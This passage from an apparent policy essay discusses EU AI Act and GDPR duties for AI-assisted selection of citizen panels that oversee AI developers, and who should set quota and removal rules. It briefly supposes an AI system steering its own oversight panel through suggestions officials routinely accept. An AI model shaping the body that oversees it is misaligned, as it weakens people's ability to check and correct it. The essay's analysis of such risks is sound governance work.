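High-risk duties include keeping records, managing risks and telling people that a system is helping to make a decision about them. For systems used in hiring, these duties were originally due to start under the Act on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027, at the latest. Organisers should treat the earlier date as binding unless they have confirmed that a postponement in force covers their system. The Act separately requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. That duty applies from August 2, 2026, and the proposal did not postpone it. An AI interviewer would have to meet it whether or not it was high-risk.

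The General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, before the AI Act. It limits decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It is unclear whether losing a chance of a panel seat is significant enough. If it is, the limits would still apply when an official approves a model's list without examining it, because that approval would not count as meaningful human involvement. The regulation also gives special protection to data on political opinions. Answers to some questions about AI policy could count as such data, so organisers who want an attitude quota may need volunteers' explicit consent.

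### Who sets the rules

The law leaves most of the important choices to the organisers, such as which population the panel represents, which quotas apply, what counts as a conflict of interest and when a member can be removed. A developer that made these decisions could influence the panel without altering the draw. An AI system that proposed them could do the same if officials routinely accepted its suggestions.

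A public authority with no role in building or promoting the system is a better choice to set the rules, though companies may still lobby it. Bagg's method of hearing both sides could help. The developer and its critics would argue in public for or against a proposed quota, and the authority would publish its reasons. Applying the same rules to every developer would also make it harder to design a quota that helps only one of them.

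Letting each panel write the rules for choosing the next would keep companies and officials from writing them, but a lenient panel could then write rules that keep lenient members in the majority. Members could instead recommend changes for the authority to consider. Any change should apply only to a later panel and be made before anyone has seen who volunteered for it.

Removal needs particular care, because removing members one by one can undo a fair draw. The authority could list the permitted grounds in advance, such as missed meetings or an undisclosed financial interest, and let members appeal to someone outside the developer and the organising team. An AI could check attendance records, but it should not decide whether a member is biased or disruptive, because it could easily mistake persistent objections to a release for disruption.
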